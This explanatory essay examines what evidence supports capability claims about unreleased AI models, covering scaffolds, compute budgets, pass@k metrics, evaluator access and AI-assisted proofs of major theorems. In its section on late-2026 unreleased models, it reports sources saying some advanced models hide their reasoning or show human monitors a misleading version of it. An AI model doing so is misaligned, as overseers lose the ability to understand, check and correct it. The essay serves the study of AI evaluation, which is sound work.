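# Evidence for capability claims about AI models that outsiders cannot query

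## What is being claimed, and why does query access matter?

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can, or cannot, do a certain kind of task at a certain rate of success. Companies that develop large AI models make such claims in product announcements, safety reports and briefings to investors and governments. When a company sells access to a model, anyone can check its claims by querying the model, which means sending it tasks and examining its responses. Outsiders cannot query an unreleased model, though the developer's own staff may use it every day. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased model, "Model 2", as more capable than any Claude model it then offered, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Some claims about unreleased models are boasts, such as that a model has proved a famous theorem, and others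 are reassurances, such as that a model could not help a novice build a weapon. In both cases, readers have only the company's word and whatever records it decides to publish.

### From a model to a tested system

A model's reported test score depends on the setup used to test it as well as on the model itself. A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Developers save many versions during training, called checkpoints, and two checkpoints can share a product name but differ in ability. To attempt a task, a checkpoint needs a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control software around it. A scaffold might let it run a program, read the error message and try again. Getting the best performance out of a checkpoint also takes work, called elicitation, such as rewording instructions, adding tools or training it a little further. The setup also includes test-time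 compute, which is the computation the model uses while attempting the task, including all parallel attempts.

Any of these can change a score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), found that changing only the scaffold shifts scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Scores on simple tests vary less. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, one OpenAI model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the prompt and settings, a difference Epoch AI could not distinguish from chance.

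The best-documented case began in December 2024, when the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains a family of abstract puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the preview scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs and 87.5% with 172 times the compute. Four months later OpenAI released o3 to the public, and the foundation tested it again. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that the released model was a different one, tuned for chat and products and using less test-time compute than the preview. It also said that the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. Both sets of scores were accurate, but a reader who assumed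 the December scores described the product "o3" was mistaken and could not have found out until April.

Something similar happened with FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. OpenAI announced a score of over 25% for o3 in December 2024, but Epoch AI measured about 10% the following April, as TechRepublic recounted in *OpenAI's o3*. Epoch AI had taken no part in OpenAI's runs, so in its notes on *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* it could only list possible reasons for the difference: a stronger internal scaffold, more test-time compute, or a different selection of questions.

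### The parts of a claim

These cases suggest that a reader needs to know which system the developer tested, on which tasks, with what budget, at what success rate, and with how much human help. Few announcements supply all five. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of this as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person a few days. The same article points out that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and announced the result. The definition is fairly informative about the tasks, but it doesn't specify the amount of human direction, the budget or the success rate. A system that finishes nine in ten such tasks would meet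 it, and so would one that finishes one in ten while a researcher discards the rest.

Each missing part allows a different mistake. Without the budget, a reader cannot tell whether a result came from a better method or more spending. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems built to do science, makes this point about research agents in general. Human help is harder to see from outside, because a person can contribute a great deal just by picking the one good answer out of fifty. For this reason, *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) would require the full log of prompts and responses behind any discovery credited to an AI. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of capability claims in academic papers, traces much of the problem with identifying the system to how results are reported after the experiment. Researchers may identify the model properly in their methods section, but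 the detail is then left out of the claims and citations that later readers rely on.

### Three kinds of claim

"It did this once", "it does this reliably" and "it cannot do this" are different claims, and they need different evidence.

One genuine success shows that a model can solve a problem. If others can check the result, as with a mathematical proof, they may not need access to the model. But a single success is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds. A model that solves a certain problem on 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts. If it does, the developer can truthfully announce that the model solved the problem.

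Measuring reliability requires a sample of tasks fixed in advance and a count that includes every failure. In ARC Prize's second round of o3 tests, for example, the model at its high reasoning setting returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks, and 82% of those answers were correct. ARC Prize kept the figure off its leaderboard because the tasks that came back first tended to be the ones the model got right, and the missing tasks tended to be ones that weaker settings also failed. Anyone who saw only the 82% would have badly overestimated the model.

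The claim that a model cannot do something is the hardest to support, because it covers every prompt, scaffold and budget that someone might later bring to the task. Failed attempts are strong evidence only if the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed. Once models score near the maximum on a test, it can no longer show that a new model falls short of some dangerous level. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had reached this point. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that the company therefore based its judgement about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

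Failing to rule out an ability is also different from showing that a model has it. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" abilities in cyberattack, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By the start of September OpenAI was saying that Astra had reached the critical threshold. Only the second statement, on its face, claims that Astra has these abilities. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require authors to match the strength of such claims to their evidence. Under the proposal, a claim whose evidence cannot be shared even in confidence could stay in the paper as context, but it could not support a conclusion that a model has crossed a danger threshold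 or is fit for release.

### What outsiders do when they can query

The simplest use of query access is to repeat a developer's tests. Epoch AI runs the same benchmarks on many models under consistent, documented settings, so the comparison doesn't depend on each developer's choice of scaffold and budget. Outsiders can also run their own tasks. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, rather than OpenAI, ran the newer ARC-AGI-3 test on GPT-6 Astra, and the model beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. This result supported OpenAI, so outside testing can help a developer whose claims are true as well as expose one whose claims are inflated.

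Finding a model's failures also takes many users and a good deal of time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and that the company paused access. If a small group of employees could find faults that the formal tests had not, millions of public users would presumably find more.

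Outsiders who cannot query a model lose all of this, and published documents are a poor replacement. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. A less visible loss is deterrence, since developers have a reason to be careful about their claims when they expect thousands of strangers to try the model soon afterwards.

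### Degrees of access

There are many levels of access between public and none. Open-weight models are at the open end because anyone can download their weights. Researchers can modify and study these models more freely than closed ones, as Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, argued in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

Public access to a closed model does not guarantee that outsiders can test all its capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added protections that block some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and pass the user to Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A member of the public who tested Fable 5 for dangerous skills in those fields might therefore have been measuring Opus 4.8.

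A developer may give selected partners a stronger model than the public gets. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public because of the hacking risk but gave it to more than 40 organisations, as Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). These partners can query the model, but they are customers with their own work to do, and nobody has asked them to audit it.

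Developers give some invited evaluators more access than the public gets. For its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guardrails) and the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it produces before answering. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Access can extend to models that the public has never seen. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer, have even more access, similar to that of its staff.

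When access is most restricted, outsiders may not know that a model exists. In March 2026, the public learned from data Anthropic had accidentally leaked that the company was testing a model stronger than any it had released (Nolan, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, 2026).

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three things that a developer can give or withhold: depth of access to the model, background information such as the developer's own test results, and time. Black-box access lets an evaluator send prompts and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and some ability to train it further. White-box access opens the internals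 fully. More depth, information and time should reduce both false negatives, where a dangerous ability goes unnoticed, and false positives, where an evaluator overrates the danger. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

Even with the most access available today, outsiders still have to trust the developer. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits and place the best current practice at the lowest. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

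### Why a developer might claim too much, or too little

Developers have an incentive to overclaim because a company that looks ahead of its rivals finds it easier to raise money, hire researchers and win prestige. They also have less obvious reasons to underclaim. Laws may impose duties on developers whose models exceed a certain level of ability. Developers also publish safety policies that commit them to costly safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, so a finding just below the threshold saves money and time. A detailed account of what a model can do also shows competitors what to try.

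In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both sets of motives at once. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and both had to persuade Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast and governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous, as Axios described in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Readers therefore cannot discount every claim by a fixed amount. Even the direction of the bias can be unclear, because an announcement that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises its strength.

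Without saying anything false, a developer can overstate a model's capabilities by publishing the best run, or understate them by not trying very hard to elicit them. Charnock and colleagues mention developers who report dangerous-capability results only with safeguards switched on, which makes a system look safer than it would be if someone bypassed them. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites an index of developers' voluntary transparency whose average score has fallen as commercial stakes have risen, with the least disclosure on training data and compute.

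### Unreleased models in late 2026

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, 2026, is the fullest account so far of the gap between public and internal models. It draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the unreleased models can be released safely. They also said that some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or show human monitors a misleading version of it. People in and around the companies were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal deployment, meaning use inside the company that built them. Some wanted to stop training new models altogether.

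OpenAI's spokesperson answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Neither spokesperson said how large the gap is.

The account rests on two dozen unnamed sources, a large number for a story of this kind, which makes outright invention unlikely. But a person can be familiar with a debate without having run the model, and employees who want their company to slow down have a reason to stress how strong its models are. "Far more powerful" also lacks all five parts of a claim. It could mean a large lead on all tasks or a dramatic lead on a few.

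Anthropic's own disclosures about Model 2 are more exact and more modest. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Model 2 scored 62.8% on the company's test of how far a model can substitute for its researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Axios reported that staff used both models heavily, and that the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured gains in ability. Those figures date from the summer, and the sources in November may well have had later models in mind.

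The strongest public evidence for their account is a proof that outsiders can read, even though they cannot query the model used to produce it. Mills points to the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had stood for more than 150 years, which an Anthropic mathematician proved with an unreleased research version of Claude.

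## What does a checkable result show about the model behind it?

Mills cited the Riemann proof as a sign that the power of unreleased models was "already on public display". That conclusion rests on four claims:

1. The theorem is true.
2. The AI system worked out the proof and did not find it somewhere.
3. The system did so without decisive human help.
4. The system would succeed again on similar problems.

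Checking the proof settles only the first claim. The others are about how the proof was produced, and most of the evidence for them is in the developer's files.

### Checking the theorem

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. A small program called the kernel does the checking, so readers don't have to trust or understand whoever wrote the proof. People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, because the kernel only checks that the proof establishes the statement as written.

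The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. If true, it tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof in a four-page note (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). He released the proof only as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper, and explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

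The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes four checks. Experts had vetted Mathlib's own formal statement of the hypothesis, so nobody had to rely on Anthropic's wording. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matches the Mathlib statement exactly. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including some written by third parties in other programming languages.

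The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check, which also covered a generalisation of the hypothesis that Alpöge had proved. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He used Claude Code, an Anthropic product, to run the check, but the checkers themselves are ordinary programs, and he published his scripts so that anyone can repeat the work without Claude.

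The theorem is true, and checking it did not require querying the model, but nobody can yet explain the proof. One specialist told *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI, that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems, which reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but proves none of them outright. The lack of an explanation matters for the other claims because experts who understand a proof can often tell which of its ideas are new and which come from earlier work.

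OpenAI's result about matrix multiplication is easier to analyze. The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how fast the work of multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers grows with n. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. By 2024, decades of research had lowered the best known upper bound on the exponent to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published a 111-page paper proving that the exponent is 9/4, or 2.25.

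One half of the proof shows that a method with exponent 9/4 exists. OpenAI had released a version of this half in early October, and human mathematicians then proved that result again in their own ways, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Rafael Pass found an independent construction, and others extended the result to every field, meaning every number system with the usual arithmetic. Shpilka (2026) wrote up the argument for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

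The other half shows that no method can do better, and the main evidence for it is the Lean proof. OpenAI supplied a short file that defines what counts as a method and how to count its operations, so readers can judge those definitions without going through the proof. Maier points out that the Lean version is slightly narrower than the paper's main theorem. The paper's theorem allows division and gives an exact lower bound for every size of grid, while the Lean version leaves out division and covers only the exponent. A reader has to look at the file to know which theorem the computer checked. It can also matter whether a result has a Lean proof at all. In October OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers, none of them formalised, after a sign error came to light.

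### Did the system work it out?

A model can give a correct solution that it did not devise. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the answers, and Weil deleted the post.

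The announcement called the solutions new without a proper search of the literature. Checking the proofs would not have revealed this mistake, because the mathematics in those papers was sound and a formal version of it would have passed Lean's checks. Public access to GPT-5 did not prevent the mistake either. Finding a forgotten paper is a useful ability, but it differs from solving an open problem.

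AI has since found new solutions to Erdős problems. One such problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős posed it in 1946 and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. On May 20, 2026, an internal OpenAI model found arrangements with many more pairs than he had conjectured, as described in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. The Fields medalist Tim Gowers observed that the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but thought no human should get credit for the solution itself. Every mathematician builds on published work in this way, whereas in the GPT-5 case the solution had already been published.

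The models are very unlikely to have copied an existing solution for the Riemann hypothesis or the 9/4 theorem, because many specialists had been looking for one and a published proof would have been famous. The risk of copying is greater for problems that few people follow, and it grows when a company releases results in bulk, as OpenAI did when it published 377 in October 2026. For such results, a developer should describe its literature search and say whether the system could search the web while it worked.

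Readers also cannot tell exactly which system produced either result. Mills describes the model behind the Riemann proof only as a "research" version of Claude. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, the model behind the 9/4 paper has no public name. Either model could be a checkpoint that its developer plans to sell or one trained specially for mathematics.

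The system a model runs in can matter as much as the model itself. In December 2026 Google DeepMind published two number theory papers that it had produced with an internal version of Gemini 4, running inside a system called Cogentic. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes how Cogentic splits a problem into several lines of attack and gives them to separate AI provers. AI reviewers then treat every step of a draft as wrong, and every citation as fake, until the provers show otherwise. If the reviewers reject a draft, the system saves any intermediate results that pass a second check. The papers are therefore evidence of what Gemini 4 can do inside Cogentic, and the same model might do much worse in a chat window.

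### What did the people do?

Human help is decisive if the system would have failed without it. That is hard to judge for the Riemann proof, which took months of work. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it.

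In the note, Alpöge gives Claude generous credit and is open about his own part, but it is a short recollection by an employee, who said he had discussed a constraint on the announcement's timing with Anthropic's leadership. It cannot show whether Claude would have reached the same setting with a less gifted guide, or with none. The full record of prompts and replies would let readers see which ideas came from whom. A better test would be to start the same checkpoint again without Alpöge's hints. If it got stuck where he had stepped in, his help was decisive.

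OpenAI discloses much less. It has named no human authors on the mathematical results it has posted since May, and the byline on the 9/4 paper is "OpenAI". Asked about the missing names on an earlier paper, a spokesperson told Quanta Magazine that it was "the result of work from everyone at OpenAI". That description would fit a model that worked alone from one prompt or one that a team of mathematicians steered for weeks. According to Torres, most of the October results came from a single prompt, but this doesn't show how the company produced the November paper.

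One indirect clue suggests that the model worked out part of the argument largely alone. On the way to the 9/4 theorem, the paper proves a new lower bound on the work needed to decide whether all the items in a list are different. The bound answers a question that had been open since the 1970s. Faisal reports that OpenAI had not noticed this until two outside mathematicians read the paper and pointed it out. If the staff had worked out that part themselves, they would probably have recognised its significance. They could still have steered the model's search, though, since people can do that without seeing everything a search finds.

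Bylines are a poor guide to what an AI system contributed. Anthropic has listed Claude as the author of a paper, while Google DeepMind still names people. David Holmes, one of the mathematicians behind the Leiden Declaration on AI in mathematics, told Quanta Magazine that an author traditionally had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for mistakes and could answer questions about the work. An AI system can do only some of these things, so a single name doesn't show who did which. Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, asks contributors to disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand.

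DeepMind's December papers come closer to what a reader needs. They concern class groups, which measure how badly unique factorisation into primes fails in certain number systems. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted many statistics of these groups. The main paper proves one of their predictions, that the 5-torsion, a part of the class group, has an average size of exactly 2 in number systems called imaginary quadratic fields. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding result for 3-torsion in 1971 but had not even shown that the average for 5-torsion was finite.

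DeepMind worked with one outside mathematician, Carlo Pagano of Concordia University, who is also a visiting researcher at the company. The paper has a section on collaboration between humans and AI, and 新智元 reports the order of events that it gives:

- Cogentic improved on a bound that had stood for 26 years, and then proved that the average is finite.
- The researchers pushed the system to aim for the exact value. It first showed that the average is greater than 1, and then that it equals 2.
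- Only then had Pagano digested enough of the argument to see its central idea. He turned it into a general method that applies to every odd prime, not just 5.
- He gave this method back to the AI systems, which used it to produce several further results, including those in the second paper.

According to the paper, Pagano learned the main idea for the first theorem from the system. His own mathematical contribution came later and matters most for the second paper, so the two papers support different claims about the system. This account is far more useful than the summary in Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), which says that the system made its discoveries "under Pagano's guidance" and might lead a reader to think that he supplied the main idea for the first theorem.

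The statement doesn't settle how much people guided the system. They chose to push it towards an exact value, although this gave little away because Cohen and Lenstra had already predicted the answer. The prompts might contain more substantial hints. Pagano is an expert in exactly this field and took his doctorate under Lenstra, as Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*. He worked on the project, so outsiders would need the logs to confirm his account. DeepMind says that Lean has verified the main theorems and that the company will post the code soon. As of December 5, outsiders knew more about the human role in this result than in the Riemann proof, but had less material for repeating the computer check.

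### Would it succeed again?

One success is weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. The success rate is even harder to estimate for a famous problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, because there is no sample of equivalent problems to test the model on.

In August 2026, an Anthropic staff member asked an unreleased research version of Claude to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude did not succeed, but it improved a related result in the attempt. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie where the hypothesis places them, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. Two Anthropic mathematicians then validated the work.

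Three months later Alpöge had a full proof. The difference between the two attempts could come from a better checkpoint, more compute, his guidance or luck. If the checkpoint improved, other users of the new model should see gains on hard problems too, but they may not if Alpöge's guidance made the difference. To separate these explanations, outsiders would need Anthropic to say whether both attempts used the same version of Claude and how much compute each used.

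No figures for compute or failed attempts have appeared in the public discussion of the Riemann and 9/4 proofs. OpenAI did say that ten earlier results, which it announced on August 1, cost less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, remarked that no one had reported how many other problems had used up the same money without being solved. The next section discusses how to count such failures.

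A developer can get around the uniqueness of famous problems by fixing a list of open problems in advance and reporting every result. Google has published something that resembles the output of such an exercise. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, Google posted six papers from Cogentic on November 25, 2026, on problems in several fields, with no human involvement beyond the initial prompt. Six results from the same system are better evidence of repeatability than one, and the statement about human involvement makes them easier to interpret. To calculate a success rate, readers would need the list of problems Google started with. Some of the necessary records should exist, since Cogentic logs its dead ends so that later attempts can avoid them.

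### When a hard result is enough

There is a good argument that much of this caution is misplaced. Generations of mathematicians tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. If no weak model could have found a proof at any price a company could pay, then the proof rules out a weak model. In terms of probability, a result favours the view that a model is strong to the extent that a strong model was more likely than a weak one to produce it. Those two likelihoods are close for a school exam but very far apart for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

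The argument holds despite Alpöge's involvement. He had been interested in the problem since he was a student, and neither he nor anyone else had solved it without Claude. The model must have added something that the world's number theorists lacked, even if it also needed help from one of them.

A checkable result shows that a system can do a task at some price and with some help. A result in research mathematics would also refute a developer's claim that its model could not do such work. For some questions about danger, that is enough, because an attacker with plenty of money may need to succeed only once.

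A proof is weaker evidence of how a model will do at other kinds of work. Suppose a proof needs 100 intermediate results and a model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one attempt is about 1 in 10³⁰. If a checker tests each result and the model can try again after a failure, it needs only about 200 tries on average. Real mathematics is much harder than this, since a large part of the work is deciding which intermediate results to aim for. But the example shows how a reliable checker lets a developer use more compute to make up for a model's mistakes. Much other work, such as running a business or planning a long experiment, has no checker that can easily catch each mistake. A model that proves great theorems with Lean's help may still be unreliable at such work.

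A proof also can't measure the gap that Mills' sources described between unreleased models and public ones. The Riemann proof shows what a research version of Claude achieved after months of work with an exceptional mathematician, but it doesn't show that the public Claude would have failed under the same conditions. Outsiders could test that because they can query the public model, but they would first need to know the conditions.

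## What should a claim say about compute and attempts?

To repeat an experiment like Alpöge's, outsiders would need to know how much computation the system used and how many times it tried. An ordinary test score depends on the same two facts. Today's models do better when they reason for longer, make more attempts or check more of their own work, so each model has a range of scores that rises with its test-time budget. A score published without a budget could come from anywhere in that range. (Training compute is a separate quantity, which matters mainly for regulation.)

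In December 2024, at OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested the o3 preview twice on the same 100 private puzzles, with very different compute budgets. The table shows how much text the model processed, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Budget | Samples per puzzle | Tokens, all puzzles | Time per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 6 | 33.5 million | 1.3 minutes | $26 | 75.7% |
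| Higher | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 13.8 minutes | $4,560 | 87.5% |

At the higher budget, the model solved about 12 more puzzles for an extra $453,000, or roughly $38,000 per additional puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. Readers can use the bottom row to judge whether the model can do such puzzles at all and the cost column to judge whether it could replace a paid worker.

Reporting only the time would have been misleading. Token use rose 170-fold but time only about tenfold, so many of the extra samples must have run in parallel. A developer could truthfully report "under 15 minutes per puzzle" for a run that cost nearly half a million dollars.

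The reported dollar cost of a run can change because prices change. ARC Prize first listed the lower-budget run on a larger set of 400 public puzzles at $6,677 (Willison, 2024). Its table now lists the same run at $66,772, apparently because the foundation switched to the prices of a more expensive model. Most of the table has since moved to a third price, $80 per million tokens, which would make the run cost about $8,900. The run used 111 million tokens whatever the price, so a developer should report tokens as well as dollars.

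### What to disclose

A developer that publishes a score or a discovery should report:

- **Tokens, time and cost for each task**, including the tasks the system failed, with the prices used.
- **The number of attempts at each task**, and how many copies of the model worked at once.
- **The rule for choosing the final answer** when the system made several attempts.
- **Tools**, such as web search, a library of papers, a programming environment or a proof checker.
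- **Retries**, meaning what happened after a crash, a refusal or a timeout, and whether the system learned anything from the failed attempt. When the released o3 returned only 93 of 100 puzzles at its medium setting, ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong.
- **Every run made**, including abandoned runs and those used to tune the setup.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, already gives outside evaluators similar advice in its *Best Practice*. It recommends that they report how hard they set the model to reason, run several trials of each task, state how they combined the trials into a score, and keep a record of the settings they tried and discarded.

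Discarded settings matter because the best of many scores can be high by chance. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on a 100-task test, and the model's true success rate on tasks of that kind is 50% with every prompt. The best of the 20 scores will still be around 59%, so a tester who reports only that score overstates the success rate by about nine points. The Network recommends tuning the setup on one part of the test and scoring it on another, and calls failing to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this work.

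A developer could describe its tests of an unreleased model, including the budget, in a few lines. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* does this in the instructions it gives to models, which it publishes in full. A model may run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each, and it has a limit of 1,000,000 tokens, counting both what it reads and what it writes. Once it has used 660,000, it must answer in its next message. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing one earns none.

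### One attempt or many

Developers summarise repeated attempts in several ways, and the choice can change a score enormously.

- **Pass@1** is the chance that a single attempt is correct.
- **Pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.
- **Majority vote** means that the system makes k attempts and submits the most common answer. Developers often label this cons@k, short for consensus.
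- **Best-of-n** means that the system makes n attempts and a selector picks one to submit. The selector can be another model, a person or a program such as Lean.

If a system solves a task on 5% of independent attempts, its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@64 is about 96%, because the probability that all 64 attempts fail is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. A typical batch of 64 contains about three correct answers and 61 wrong ones, and somebody has to identify the correct ones.

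Best-of-64 also succeeds 96% of the time with a perfect selector, but only 5% of the time with one that picks at random. Real selectors fall somewhere between these. A selector that approves every correct answer and one wrong answer in twenty will approve about three correct answers and three wrong ones, so its final choice will be right only about half the time. More attempts won't help much, because the approved wrong answers increase along with the correct ones.

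Majority voting needs no selector, but it works only when the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a system gives the correct answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 10% of the time, the correct answer will get more votes than that wrong one in only about one in nine batches of 64 attempts. A system that is right 60% of the time will have a correct majority in about 93% of such batches. Voting therefore makes a fairly good system look very reliable and can make a poor one look worse. It also requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, which rules out most proofs.

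The appropriate measure depends on how someone will use the system. A customer who asks once and acts on the reply needs pass@1. Pass@64 is useful for a mathematician with a proof checker, or for an attacker who can easily test whether each attempted break-in worked.

In February 2025, OpenAI employees objected to charts published by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The charts showed xAI's Grok 3 reasoning models beating OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition. Grok 3's top scores came from majority votes over 64 attempts, but the charts left out the corresponding score for o3-mini-high and gave only its single-attempt score. On single attempts, the Grok 3 models scored lower than o3-mini-high. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similar charts, although those compared OpenAI's models with one another.

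The comparison could be unfair even if all the numbers were accurate, because a vote over 64 attempts and a single attempt measure different things. Adding the missing score would have fixed that, but it would not have shown how much compute either system used, and 64 short attempts can use less compute than one long one.

### Why attempts are not independent

The 96% figure assumed that each attempt has a 5% chance of success, regardless of how the others turn out. Real attempts use the same weights, and usually the same prompt and scaffold, so they tend to fail in the same ways. Tasks also differ in difficulty. A model that averages 5% on a 100-task test might have a 5% chance on every task, in which case it would solve about 96 of them with 64 attempts at each. Or it might always solve five tasks and never solve the other 95, in which case it would still solve five with 64 attempts at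 each.

FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that Epoch AI launched in September 2026, provides unusually good data on this. Models must prove or disprove, in Lean, 68 conjectures from Thomas Bloom's list of open Erdős problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom report repeated attempts by a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. The model disproved one conjecture in all six attempts and proved another in all four. It solved a third in two of four attempts, and two more in one of three attempts each. It failed all 172 attempts across 56 others.

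Of those 192 attempts, 14 succeeded, or about 7%. If every attempt had the same independent 7% chance, the model should have solved about 13 different conjectures, but it solved only five. The comparison is rough because the attempts had different budgets and setups, but those differences are unlikely to explain six successes out of six on one conjecture and none on most of the others. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the six disproofs contained only three distinct arguments.

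A developer therefore shouldn't calculate pass@64 from an average success rate. It should make at least 64 attempts at each task and count. If it makes n attempts at a task and c of them are correct, the standard estimate of pass@k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

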